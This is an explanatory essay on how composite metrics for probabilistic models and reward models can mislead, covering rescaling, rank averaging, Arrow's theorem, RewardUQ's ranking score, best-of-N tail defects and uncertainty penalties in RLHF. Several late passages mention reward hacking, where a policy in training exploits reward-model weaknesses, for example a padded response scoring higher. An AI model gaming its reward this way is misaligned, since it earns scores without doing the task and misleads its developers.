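For some metrics, neither higher nor lower is always better. Lower entropy is an improvement only among calibrated models, and 90% intervals should cover the outcome about 90% of the time. *ScoringBench* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026), a benchmark for models that predict numerical columns in data tables, therefore ranks models by how far their coverage is from the target.

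The units of each metric affect its weight in a combined score. In an unweighted sum of the Brier score and log loss, log loss has about five times as much influence, because the four models' log losses span 0.242 while their Brier scores span 0.049.

Averaging overlapping metrics also gives extra weight to whatever they share. *FinTrace* (2026), a benchmark for language models that use financial tools, averages nine metrics equally. An LLM judge supplies six of them, so it determines two-thirds of the score. To test how much the ranking depends on any single metric, *FinTrace* removes one at a time and ranks its 13 models again. Without the progress metric, the order has a rank correlation of 0.974 with the published one, which is the value of Kendall's tau when two adjacent models out of 13 swap places. Removing one judged metric leaves the other five in the score, so this check can miss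 a bias that they share. *FinTrace* therefore also tests versions of the score that group related metrics.

The Brier score already includes a calibration term, reliability, so a composite that adds ECE to it counts calibration twice. Model D scores better than Model B on the Brier score alone (0.181 against 0.188), but Model B scores better once ECE is added (0.188 against 0.199). The true probabilities still score best, because they minimize both the Brier score and ECE. But an evaluator who uses this composite is, perhaps unintentionally, penalizing poor calibration more than a lack of resolution that raises the Brier score by the same amount.

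Adding raw entropy does more damage, because it rewards overconfidence. The sum of the Brier score and mean entropy is 0.405 for the overconfident Model C and 0.664 for Model A. If the true probability is q and the model reports p, the expected sum is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q) + H(p)

where H(p) is the entropy of the prediction. The second derivative with respect to p is 2 − 1/(p(1 − p)), which is never above −2. The curve therefore bends downwards everywhere, and the best report is always 0 or 1. Log loss rises steeply enough near 0 and 1 to prevent such extreme reports, but its sum with entropy is still improper. On a close pair, where the true probability is 0.6, the best report is about 0.82.

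### Sums, rescaling, ranks and products

Suppose Model X has a Brier score of 0.16 and a log loss of 0.60, while Model Y has 0.18 and 0.50. We compare them alongside a third model, either V (0.25 and 0.65) or W (0.19 and 3.0). Both V and W are worse than X and Y on both metrics, so neither should affect which of X and Y ranks higher. The table shows the winner and the composite scores of X and Y under five common methods. Lower is better for both metrics and for the composite scores.

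| Method | With V | With W |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sum | Y (0.76 vs 0.68) | Y (0.76 vs 0.68) |
| Min-max scaling, then mean | Y (0.33 vs 0.11) | X (0.02 vs 0.33) |
| Z-scores, then mean | Y (−0.28 vs −0.72) | X (−0.82 vs −0.20) |
| Average rank | Tie (1.5 vs 1.5) | Tie (1.5 vs 1.5) |
| Geometric mean | Y (0.310 vs 0.300) | Y (0.310 vs 0.300) |

Min-max scaling gives the best model on each metric 0 and the worst 1, and places the others proportionally between them. With V present, X has scaled losses of 0 on the Brier score and 0.67 on log loss, while Y has 0.22 and 0, so Y wins. With W present, X has 0 and 0.04, while Y has 0.67 and 0, so X wins. X leads by 0.02 on the Brier score and Y leads by 0.10 on log loss, so X wins exactly when the range of the log losses is more than five times the range of the Brier scores. A single bad model can determine that range. Because log loss has no upper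 limit, one model that gave a probability of one in a million to a few outcomes that occurred can make the log loss differences among all the others almost irrelevant.

Z-scores have the same weakness. They subtract the average over the compared models and divide by the standard deviation, and W raises the standard deviation of the log losses from 0.08 to 1.42.

Min-max scaling is still common. *TML-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on data science competitions, scores the best model in each setting 1 and the worst 0. *TabPFN-3* (2026), a report on a model for data tables, does the same for each metric on every dataset and test split. It counts the tuned and default versions of a model separately, so adding a default version could change other models' scores.

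With fixed reference points, a model's combined score doesn't depend on which other models are compared. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) sets a lower reference f and an upper reference h for each evaluation and converts a raw score s to (s − f)/(h − f). Raw scores outside the references convert to values below 0 or above 1, which are not clipped. For preference probabilities, a natural lower reference is a model that always predicts 0.5, which has a Brier score of 0.25 and a log loss of 0.693. If the upper reference is a loss of zero, X scores 0.25 and Y scores 0.28.

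The upper reference is harder to justify because noisy labels make a loss of zero impossible and the true minimum is usually unknown. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) estimates both references from the best and worst scores in resampled test data, so they again depend on the models being compared. The Beam developers raised their upper reference as stronger models appeared, but aggregates from before and after such a change are not comparable.

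Averaging ranks limits the influence of outliers, so W has no more effect than V. But a third model can still break the tie between X and Y if it falls between them on one metric. A model with a Brier score of 0.17 and a log loss of 0.65 pushes Y into third place on the Brier score, so X wins. Y wins if the third model instead scores 0.25 and 0.55, because X then drops to third on log loss. With ranks, a lead of 0.0001 also counts as much as a lead of 0.1.

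The geometric mean multiplies the metrics and takes a root, so changing a metric's unit multiplies every model's result by the same factor and can't change the ranking. The method treats a 10% improvement on any metric as equally valuable, but percentages depend on label noise. For example, scoring against vote shares instead of single labels lowers every Brier score equally and leaves log loss unchanged. If this lowered the Brier scores of X and Y by 0.10, from 0.16 and 0.18 to 0.06 and 0.08, X would then rank above Y.

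A value of zero causes a worse problem. Model B has an ECE of zero, so the geometric mean of its Brier score, log loss and ECE is also zero. Model B therefore ties with Model A for the best possible result, although it can't distinguish clear pairs from close ones. The log loss of a continuous prediction can also be negative, in which case the geometric mean may not exist.

### Arrow's theorem applied to metrics

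The trouble with ranks is not specific to averaging them. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that every method of combining rankings has some such flaw. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, treat metrics as voters and models as candidates. With at least three models and two metrics, no method that uses only the rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- It produces a complete and consistent ranking for every possible combination of metric rankings.
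- If every metric ranks one model above another, so does the overall ranking.
- No single metric always decides the result.
- The order of two models depends only on how the metrics order those two.

Average ranks fail the last condition. Majority voting, where one model beats another if it is better on more of the metrics, meets it but can fail the first. The example models show this when the metrics are the Brier score, log loss and entropy, with lower values counting as better. Model D beats Model B on the Brier score and entropy, Model B beats Model C on the Brier score and log loss, and Model C beats Model D on log loss and entropy. These results form a cycle, so the three models have no consistent order. Replacing entropy with ECE removes the cycle and gives the order A, B, D, C.

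Gordienko and colleagues found such cycles in published results from HELM, a benchmark suite that records several metrics for each language model. They looked at the 57 subjects of the MMLU exam questions. In formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and answer length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and length. They searched sets of three accuracy and efficiency metrics and found cycles in 51 subjects.

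Average ranks avoided the cycles, but adding one model reversed the order of some of the others in 44 of the 57 subjects. In world history, adding Llama-2 moved Claude-3-Opus from third place to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5, even though Llama-2 was less accurate than all 15 models already in the comparison.

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, had earlier applied Arrow's theorem with tasks as the voters. In their worked example, three models compete on nine tasks, and the first two tie with ten pairwise wins each. A fourth model then joins without changing the order of the first three on any task. It loses to the second model nine times but to the first only six times, which breaks the tie in favour of the second by 19 wins to 16. (The paper gives 17, but its rankings add up to 16.)

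*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) calls a method ordinal if it uses only rankings and cardinal if it also uses the sizes of the scores. Arrow's theorem covers only ordinal methods, but adding a third model can also reverse the order of models X and Y under min-max scaling, which is cardinal. Summing raw scores avoids this problem, but the result depends on the units. Zhang and Hardt point out that a task with a large scale can determine the ranking by itself when scores are averaged.

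In tests on seven cardinal and eleven ordinal benchmarks, the more differently a benchmark's tasks ranked the models, the more its final ranking changed after irrelevant alterations, such as adding weak models or random labels. A composite score is therefore least stable when its metrics measure different things, which is also when a single metric is least adequate.

*Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) proposes replacing average scores with rules from voting theory. Gordienko and colleagues show when the simplest of these rules, majority voting, works. One sufficient condition is that any two metrics order at most one pair of models differently. Another, for an odd number of metrics, is that the models can be arranged in a line, for example from small to large, so that each metric ranks models highest at one position and lower the further they are from it in either direction.

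In their HELM data, majority voting gave a consistent ranking every time with three accuracy metrics, and 81% of the time with one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics. When there is no consistent ranking, they recommend looking for a model that beats all the others. If there is none, they report a shortlist, the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. Of 80 OpenML datasets, 40 had a consistent ranking and another 21 had a model that beat all the others. A shortlist was possible for 18 of the remaining 19. In the four-model example with entropy, Model A beats each of the others, so the cycle among B, C and D matters only to someone who can't use Model A.

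### The ranking score in RewardUQ

*RewardUQ* contains a composite designed specifically for reward models with intervals. The paper compares four ways of producing a reward r and an uncertainty u for each response:

- an ensemble of 20 small neural networks on top of one frozen language model;
- an ensemble of eight LoRA adapters, which are small trainable additions to a language model's layers;
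- one fine-tuned language model, run 20 times with random parts of its final representation switched off (dropout);
- a single linear layer on a frozen language model, with a Gaussian distribution over the layer's weights (the Bayesian method).

In the ensembles, u is the standard deviation of the members' rewards. Two members could agree on every pair but give rewards that differ by a constant, which would then appear as uncertainty. Training pulls the rewards towards zero to stop this.

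The base models came from the Qwen 3 family, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and from the Skywork series, which had already been trained on about 26 million preference pairs. The researchers chose the training settings on UltraFeedback, which has about 62,000 training pairs and 1,000 validation pairs. They then repeated the training on datasets of about 77,000 and 273,000 pairs, and used RewardBench for the final test.

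The composite begins with the interval from r minus a multiple of u to r plus the same multiple. A prediction is confident if the intervals of the two responses don't overlap, and true if the preferred response has the higher r. Every pair therefore falls into one of four groups: confident and true (CT), unconfident and true (UT), confident and false (CF), or unconfident and false (UF). With T = CT + UT and F = CF + UF, the ranking score is

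RS = CT / (T + αF) − CF / (F + αT)

Higher scores are better. The parameter α ranges from 0 to 1. When α is 0, the score is the share of true predictions that are confident minus the share of false predictions that are confident. When α is 1, the score is the number of confident true predictions minus the number of confident false ones, divided by the number of pairs. The paper uses α = 0.2 as a compromise.

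The choice of α can change which model ranks first. The table compares two invented models that both pick the preferred response in 75 of 100 pairs. The last column shows the cautious model with its intervals shrunk to single points, which makes every prediction confident.

| | Cautious | Bold | Cautious, no intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and true | 50 | 70 | 75 |
| Unconfident and true | 25 | 5 | 0 |
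| Confident and false | 5 | 18 | 25 |
| Unconfident and false | 20 | 7 | 0 |
| Score, α = 0 | 0.467 | 0.213 | 0 |
| Score, α = 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.425 | 0.313 |
| Score, α = 1 | 0.450 | 0.520 | 0.500 |

At α = 0.2, the cautious model scores 50/(75 + 5) − 5/(25 + 15) = 0.625 − 0.125 = 0.5. It beats the bold model at α = 0 and α = 0.2 but loses at α = 1, where deleting its intervals would improve its score.

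These results follow from a threshold built into the formula. If w is the model's accuracy, making a group of unconfident predictions confident raises the score when the share of true predictions in the group exceeds

(w + α(1 − w)) / (1 + α)

For a model with 75% accuracy, the required share is 75% at α = 0, 67% at α = 0.2 and 50% at α = 1. At α = 1, a model gains from being confident about anything it gets right more than half the time. At lower values of α, the required share is higher for more accurate models.

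A single score loses some of the information in the four counts. *RewardUQ* gives examples of models that tie with the model in the first row below at either α = 0 or α = 1. The 0.2 column shows how the models rank at the α the paper chose.

| CT | UT | CF | UF | Accuracy | α = 0 | α = 0.2 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 2 | 8 | 91% | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| 42 | 63 | 1 | 4 | 95% | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
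| 70 | 30 | 5 | 5 | 91% | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| 40 | 8 | 2 | 60 | 44% | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| 48 | 52 | 10 | 0 | 91% | −0.52 | 0.14 | 0.35 |

At α = 0, a model that is confident in 42 pairs gets the same score as one that is confident in 75. At α = 1, a model with 91% accuracy gets the same score as one with 44%, because the score doesn't depend on whether unconfident predictions are true. The compromise breaks these ties, but it gives the 44% model a much higher score than the 91% model (0.63 against 0.33). For any α below 1, turning an unconfident false prediction into an unconfident true one lowers the score, because it raises the first denominator and reduces the second.

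The researchers selected a model in two stages. They first kept the training settings with an ECE under 0.05 and a bound calibration error under 0.01, then chose the one with the highest score at α = 0.2. Bound calibration error measures how far observed frequencies fall outside the predicted range. This procedure excludes the extreme case, the model with 44% accuracy, which is right on only 12% of its unconfident pairs and so could not pass the ECE limit. A milder case could pass. A model with 45 unconfident true predictions and 23 unconfident false ones has an accuracy of 77% and a score of 0.40, still above the 0.33 of the model with 91% accuracy.

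The limits are themselves uncertain. When an evaluator counts each pair in both orders and uses ten bins, only five of the bins contain independent information. With 1,000 pairs, a calibrated model could then have an expected ECE of up to about 0.03 from sampling noise alone. Meeting the limits on UltraFeedback also didn't guarantee the same calibration on RewardBench, where the errors typically stayed below 0.10 and 0.04.

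The number of confident predictions depends on the interval multiplier, which was 2 for the ensemble of small networks and the dropout method but 0.5 for the Bayesian method. Suppose two responses have rewards of 2.0 and 0.8, each with an uncertainty of 0.5. With a multiplier of 2, the intervals run from 1.0 to 3.0 and from −0.2 to 1.8, so they overlap and the prediction is unconfident. With a multiplier of 0.5, they run from 1.75 to 2.25 and from 0.55 to 1.05, so the prediction is confident.

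Using one multiplier for every method wouldn't be fair either, because the methods' uncertainties have different meanings. To save computation, the Bayesian method leaves out weights of at most 0.25 from its formula, which at least halves u wherever the data outweigh the prior assumptions. A fairer comparison would tune the multiplier for each method on the same validation data, or show the scores over a range of multipliers.

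The Bayesian method had the highest score in most settings but scored below the ensemble of small networks on UltraFeedback. The choice of base model mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that kept the language model frozen did much better with a Skywork model than with an ordinary Qwen 3 model, and Skywork models had both higher accuracy and more confident true predictions. Increasing model size helped less as models got larger, which the paper attributes to overconfidence. The finding about base models is more reliable than the ranking of methods, because a comparison of two base models under the same method uses the same multiplier.

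### Alternatives to a composite

Unlike a weighted sum, thresholds followed by a ranking, as in *RewardUQ*, don't let a very good result on one metric compensate for an unacceptable result on another. Thresholds suit real requirements, such as a limit on how often a model may give the preferred response a probability near zero, but they work less well as a general filter. An ECE limit of 0.05 admits Models A, B and D but rejects Model C, which recalibration could turn into Model A. The limit also rejects a model with an ECE of 0.051 and admits one with 0.049, even when the difference is well within sampling noise. The evaluator still has to choose a metric for the ranking, and whether Model B or Model D comes after Model A depends on whether that metric is the Brier score or log loss.

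Another option is to report every model that no other model dominates. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. This requires no weights and no common unit. On the Brier score, log loss and ECE, Model A dominates the other three. If Model A is excluded, the list contains Models B and D, because B dominates C, while B is better than D on log loss and ECE but worse on the Brier score. Adding a model that is worse than the others on every metric can change a min-max ranking, but it never changes this list.

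However, the list's usefulness depends on the metrics chosen. If entropy is added to the comparison, with lower values counted as better, Models C and D are listed alongside Model A because each has lower entropy than Model A. With many metrics, the list may include almost every model.

A single proper score avoids most of the problems of a composite. It combines calibration and sharpness without separate weights, and a model's result doesn't depend on which other models are evaluated. Decomposing the score shows how much recalibration could improve a poor result. The evaluator must still choose which score to use, and Landsgesell and colleagues argue in their earlier paper on tabular data that this choice should depend on the decision being made and its risks.

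*ScoringBench* reports many scores side by side instead of combining them. Its results from September 2026 cover 101 datasets and 44 metrics, including the CRPS, interval scores and versions of the CRPS that emphasize one tail of the distribution. It combines each metric's results across datasets, so each metric has its own ranking. It reports sharpness, coverage and a test based on the probability integral transform as diagnostics alongside the proper scores.

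For each metric, *ScoringBench* ranks models both by average rank and by average z-score. The two rankings have a mean correlation of about 0.97, so the method of combining datasets makes little difference there. The choice of proper score matters more, because it changes the order of the models. The paper also cites a 2013 study by Edgar Merkle and Mark Steyvers in which Brier and log loss rankings had a correlation of only 0.15, compared with the 0.991 that Bickel found for exam answers.

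Average ranks can make a small but consistent advantage look large, so the size of a difference still matters when a paper reports several scores. On the CRPS, the two best models in *ScoringBench* have average ranks of 8.72 and 8.73. A fine-tuned version of an older model comes third with 11.08, and the same model without fine-tuning has 18.21. Yet the paper classifies the differences between the leading model and the fine-tuned versions as negligible.

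When the decision is known, its costs can replace arbitrary weights. Suppose a developer uses a reward model to label pairs automatically, but can ask the user instead at a cost of 1. If a wrong label costs 5, accepting the model's choice is worthwhile only when the model gives it a probability above 0.8. The threshold falls to 0.5 if a wrong label costs 2, and rises to 0.98 if it costs 50. The table shows the average cost per pair.

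| Cost of a wrong label | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.83 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.88 |

When errors cost little, the developer accepts every label and the ranking matches the one by accuracy. At an error cost of 5, it matches the one by Brier score. At 50, Models A and B tie because neither is confident enough for the developer to skip asking about any pair, and Model D falls behind B because of its few extreme mistakes. Asking about every pair, which requires no reward model, costs 1.00, so in the last two rows Model C is worse than having no reward model.

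All the entries are in the same unit, so they need no rescaling, and adding another model can't change them. The average cost is also a proper score, because a model can't lower its expected cost by reporting a false probability. It isn't strictly proper, since the cost depends only on which side of the threshold the probability falls. If the costs vary or are uncertain, the evaluator can average over several thresholds, which gives the Brier score when all thresholds have equal weight.

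## Whether better metric values mean a more useful reward model

If a developer asks the user whenever a reward model's probability falls below a threshold, miscalibration can directly lead to unnecessary questions or missed ones. Other uses need less information than the exact probability.

| Use | What it depends on | Does recalibrating with one increasing function matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N selection | Order of responses to a prompt | No |
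| Building pairs of better and worse responses for training | Order of responses to a prompt | No |
| Reinforcement learning on the rewards | Gaps between rewards | Yes |
| Setting a sampling budget | Success probability | Yes |
| Penalising uncertain rewards in training | Means and spreads | Yes |

Park and colleagues point out that an increasing transformation of the scores can't change which response scores highest. Models A, B and C in the four-model example would therefore pick the same response from every pair, although their log losses range from 0.499 to 0.727. Some corrections, such as the quantile regression that Park and colleagues use, can change the order of responses because they also draw on the reward model's internal state.

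A system that abstains on the 10% of questions with the lowest predicted success only needs to rank the questions correctly. If it instead abstains whenever predicted success is below 20%, it needs accurate probabilities.

### Sampling budgets

Developers can save computation by sampling fewer solutions to easy questions than to hard ones. Suppose each solution is correct with probability p, independently of the others. All n solutions are then wrong with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one correct solution reaches a target C when n is at least

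n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

The table shows the budgets for a target of 99%, and what happens if the true success probability is 0.2.

| Predicted p | Samples | Actual chance of a correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 2 | 36% |
| 0.5 | 7 | 79% |
| 0.2 | 21 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 44 | Over 99.9% |

Overestimating the success probability reduces accuracy, while underestimating it only wastes computation, so Park and colleagues put the 10% quantile of the predicted probability into the formula instead of the median. Even a correct budget ensures only that the samples are likely to include a correct solution, and the reward model still has to pick it out.

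They tested this method with a target of 99% and a maximum of 64 samples. They used the recalibrated process reward model only to set the number of samples, and always chose the final answer with the original scores. The table shows the accuracy for some of their solvers, with the average number of samples in brackets.

| Solver and test | 1 sample | 64 samples | Uncalibrated budget | Calibrated budget |
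|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, MATH500 | 22.6% | 47.6% | 22.8% (1.0) | 46.2% (41) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH500 | 79.9% | 85.4% | 79.9% (1.0) | 83.7% (15) |
| R1-Qwen-7B, MATH500 | 75.6% | 86.4% | 75.7% (1.0) | 85.7% (20) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, AIME | 8.9% | 11.7% | 9.2% (1.2) | 18.9% (58) |
| R1-Qwen-7B, AIME | 14.1% | 26.7% | 14.3% (1.2) | 18.0% (62) |

The uncalibrated scores were so high that almost every question got only one sample, whichever solver was used. Calibrated budgets kept most of the benefit of 64 samples on MATH500. Part of the saving may come simply from sampling less, since a fixed budget of 15 might also come close to 83.7% for Qwen-2.5-7B. On AIME, the calibrated budgets were close to 64, yet accuracy was well above the fixed budget's for one solver and well below it for the other. With only 60 questions, chance could explain much of these differences.

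The method also worked for beam search, which repeatedly extends several partial solutions and keeps the most promising ones. On MATH500, R1-Qwen-7B used 33% of the usual computation, and its accuracy rose from 82.8% to 84.6%.

A perfectly calibrated reward model can still lead to poor sampling budgets. Suppose half of the questions have a success probability of 0.9 and half have 0.1, but the reward model can't tell them apart. Predicting 0.5 for every question is perfectly calibrated. The formula then gives each question 7 samples, which leaves the hard questions with only a 52% chance of getting a correct solution.

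Ma and colleagues avoid this problem by averaging the chance of success over the whole predicted distribution. If the model puts half of its probability on 0.9 and half on 0.1, their rule gives each question 38 samples, and the average chance of a correct solution reaches 99%. A model that could distinguish easy questions from hard ones would need only 2 samples for each easy question and 44 for each hard one to reach the same target, an average of 23. Accounting for the spread of the prediction therefore prevents the shortfall, but reaching the target with fewer samples requires better resolution.

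Ma and colleagues varied the target from 50% to 99.9%. With uncalibrated scores, the number of samples barely changed and accuracy stayed flat. With calibrated distributions, accuracy rose steadily with the budget, and two strong solvers came close to their highest accuracy on MATH500 with about a tenth of the maximum budget. They caution that recalibration can't fix a reward model that ranks solutions poorly. Both studies cover only mathematics.

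### Selection from the top of the score distribution

Best-of-N selection doesn't need calibrated probabilities, but average ranking accuracy can also be misleading, as Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Whether or Where?*. If a developer samples N responses to a prompt, the chance that none of them is in the top 1% of possible responses by score is 0.99^N. The winner therefore comes from the top 1% with probability 1 − 0.99^N, which is 4% for N = 4, 15% for N = 16 and 47% for N = 64. At N = 64, about half of the selected responses come from a region that makes up only 1% of an average over all responses.

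If Q(u) is the average true quality of responses at rank u, the expected quality of the selected response is

V(N) = ∫ Q(u) · N · u^(N − 1) du, for u from 0 to 1

The formula contains only ranks, so rescaling the scores has no effect. More samples can lower the expected quality only if Q falls somewhere as the rank rises.

For example, suppose a response's chance of being correct equals its rank u, except that all responses in the top 1% are wrong.

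| Samples | Correct, no defect | Correct, top 1% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 49% |
| 4 | 80% | 76% |
| 10 | 91% | 81% |
| 64 | 98% | 51% |

The defect lowers the chance that a correct response outscores a wrong one only from 83% to 81%. This drop would barely show on a benchmark of response pairs, but the defect removes nearly all the benefit of sampling 64 responses.

Gui and colleagues trace such defects to the errors in the scores. If errors are independent of quality and follow a Gaussian distribution, responses with higher scores are always better on average. If very large errors are more common than under a Gaussian, an extreme score may reflect the error more than the response's quality. With heavy enough tails, the expected quality of the selected response eventually falls back to that of a random one as more responses are sampled. Selection can become worse than random if the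 errors are largest for bad responses. In one simulation with errors of this kind, sampling more responses eventually lowered quality even though the scores ordered 83% of pairs correctly.

To detect these failures, Gui and colleagues compare the top-ranked responses with all responses:

tail excess = 1/(1 − τ) · ∫ (Q(u) − average quality) du, for u from τ to 1

With τ = 0.875, this is the average quality of the top eighth minus the overall average. A negative value means the highest-scoring responses are worse than random ones. Gui and colleagues call this tail calibration. It concerns ranks rather than stated probabilities, so a model with a very high ECE could do well on it.

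They tested the statistic on public data from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024), which contain 32 responses per prompt with known correctness. The test covered 13 reward models on each of five tasks (general knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and following instructions), for 65 combinations. Tail excess was negative in only six combinations, all of them in coding. In three of these, using the reward model to choose from 32 programs instead of taking one at random lowered the share of correct programs by 8 to 17 percentage points.

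Gui and colleagues then used half of the data for each combination to decide whether to cap N, and the other half to test the cap. They repeated this with the halves swapped, for a total of 130 tests. A cap clearly helped in nine tests, eight in coding and one in science. The table shows how well three measures predicted these nine tests.

| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Tail excess | 0.983 |
| Ranking accuracy | 0.972 |
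| Spread of the highest scores | 0.355 |

The difference between the first two is small enough to be due to chance. Checking ranking accuracy on the intended task would therefore have caught most of these failures. Tail excess is more useful for deciding how many samples are safe. In the six combinations with negative values, the caps raised accuracy by 9.2 percentage points over always using 32 samples. A softer rule, which favours high-ranking responses without always choosing the top one, gained the same amount.

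Accuracy can fall with more samples even when the tail excess is positive. In the example where the top 1% is wrong, the excess over the top eighth is +0.37, yet going from 10 to 32 samples lowers accuracy from 81% to 70%. Detecting a defect that narrow requires computing the excess over a narrower tail, which takes more labelled responses per prompt.

### Penalties for uncertain rewards in training

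Hahami and colleagues, who propose lowering uncertain rewards to prevent reward hacking (higher scores without better responses), derive a formula for the reduction by imagining an adversary who can replace the predicted reward distribution with a worse one, but pays a cost for moving away from the original. The resulting reward is

−β · ln E[e^(−r/β)]

where E is the average over the predicted distribution of the reward r. For a Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation s, it simplifies to

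m − s²/(2β)

A large β gives the mean, and a β close to zero gives the lowest reward the distribution allows. Hahami and colleagues suggest setting β to the strength of the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. With a typical value of 0.05, the reduction is 10s², so doubling the stated standard deviation quadruples the reduction.

This sensitivity is a problem because preferences don't determine the scale of a Gaussian reward model. Suppose one response has a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and another has 1.8 and 0.1. After the reductions, their rewards are 1.6 and 1.7, so the second response scores higher. Halving all four numbers leaves every preference probability unchanged, but the reduced rewards become 0.90 and 0.875, so the first scores higher. Two models with the same Brier score and log loss on preferences can therefore push training in opposite directions.

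The Gaussian formula can also give far too low a value for an ensemble. Suppose eight members give a response a reward of 2 and two give it −1. The mean is 1.4 and the variance is 1.44. With β = 0.1, the exact formula gives −0.84, while the Gaussian formula gives −5.8, far below any member's reward. Small ensembles also give poor estimates of the variance. Hahami and colleagues put the typical relative error at 71% for five members.

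Their paper contains no experiments but cites earlier work by Thomas Coste and colleagues, who found that cautious ways of combining an ensemble's rewards reduced reward hacking. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues reached similar conclusions but noted that the ensemble's members can make the same mistakes, which keeps the spread of their rewards small where a penalty is most needed.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies a discount within group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples a group of responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages each response. In the paper's example, a concise, helpful response gets a reward of 8 and a padded one mistakenly gets 20.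 The group mean is 9, so the helpful response has an advantage of −0.15 and the padded one has +1.66.

Their method turns the width of each response's prediction interval into a noise variance. It then estimates the variance of the true rewards, called the signal variance, by subtracting the average noise variance from the variance of the group's rewards. The new advantage is

signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance) × (reward − group mean) / √(signal variance)

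Suppose the padded response has a noise variance of 100 and the other three in the group have 1. The discount then reduces the padded response's advantage from 1.66 to 0.40, as intended. But the mistaken reward still counts fully towards the group mean, so the helpful response's advantage also falls, from −0.15 to −0.22, and training discourages it more than it would without the discount.

The method also overestimates the noise when it converts interval width to a standard deviation. For a Gaussian, a 90% interval is 3.29 standard deviations wide, but the method divides the width by 1.645. This makes the noise variance four times too large, so the discount is stronger than the model's uncertainty justifies.

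Pan and colleagues tested the predictions on three datasets with known ratings. They kept the half of the responses with the lowest stated uncertainty and measured how much of the variation in ratings the predictions explained. On HelpSteer, their method explained 54.3%, compared with 52.7% for the best competing methods and 35.7% for a standard model on a random half. Their method also did best on the other two datasets. But this test uses only the order of the uncertainties, while the discount uses their size, so making every interval ten times as wide would leave the test results unchanged and nearly eliminate the advantages in training.

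Pan and colleagues state in their abstract that the method reduces reward hacking, but their experiments involve no reinforcement learning, and they leave that evaluation to future work. Their paper and the one by Hahami and colleagues, both from 2026, therefore give reasons to expect a benefit from discounting uncertain rewards, but neither measures that benefit.

### Offline metrics and results after training

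The most direct way to validate a metric is to train language models with different reward models and check whether the reward models with better metric values produce better language models. Frick and colleagues did this in 2024 with nine reward models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model ranked the responses to each prompt. Each training pair combined the top-ranked response, marked as preferred, with one from a randomly chosen rank. The researchers then used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train a copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs, and collected 12,190 votes on the trained models from Chatbot Arena users.

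Of the seven metrics calculated on human preferences, accuracy best predicted the final Arena score. The published correlations are 0.71 for overall accuracy and −0.06 for the paper's version of the Brier score. Lower Brier scores are better, so a useful one would have a strongly negative correlation. Training with Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, one of the two reward models with the best Brier score, produced a language model with an Arena score of 1173, about the same as the 1178 that Llama scored without the extra training.

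This is weak evidence about the Brier score of preference probabilities. Frick and colleagues graded each reward model's predictions about the ranking of 20 language models, not about individual votes. The training pairs depended only on the order of the scores, so recalibrating a reward model could not have changed the outcome. With only nine models, the 95% interval for the accuracy correlation runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.9.

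Frick and colleagues also found that accuracy in a reward model's weaker categories, such as mathematics or hard prompts, predicted the results better than average accuracy did, with a correlation as high as 0.80. They suggest that a language model in training can exploit a weakness in any one area. Among these nine models, scores on the original RewardBench were negatively correlated with the results, so a widely used accuracy benchmark can also be misleading.

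*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, tests selection separately from training. For selection, it used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 responses on seven benchmarks, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. A reward model's average score on RewardBench 2, which mostly measures accuracy, had a correlation of 0.87 with its results in this test.

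Malik and colleagues then trained a language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with 17 of the reward models and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The benchmark identified poor reward models but did not distinguish among better ones, since those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 all led to similar performance. Some of the highest-scoring reward models led to much worse performance because they were built on a different base model from the language model being trained. Performance also dropped when the reward model was trained on different kinds of prompts from those used in PPO.

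One part of RewardBench 2 measures more than accuracy. It uses questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and checks whether the reward gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the right ones. If the gaps among equally good answers are large, training makes a language model favour one of them arbitrarily. Scores on this part had a weaker correlation with best-of-16 results, as expected, since choosing one correct answer over another doesn't make the selected answer worse.

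Malik and colleagues also cite Noam Razin and colleagues, who found that RLHF results depend on the reward model's accuracy and on how much its rewards vary between responses to the same prompt, which accuracy doesn't measure.

None of these studies tested whether a better log loss, a lower ECE or more reliable intervals lead to better training. *RewardUQ* directly compares reward models that produce intervals, but it does not train language models with them, and it acknowledges that its ranking score may not capture every aspect of usefulness. The PPO results also suggest caution in applying *RewardUQ*'s finding that the base model is important, because the base model with the best score may be a poor match for the language model a developer wants to train.
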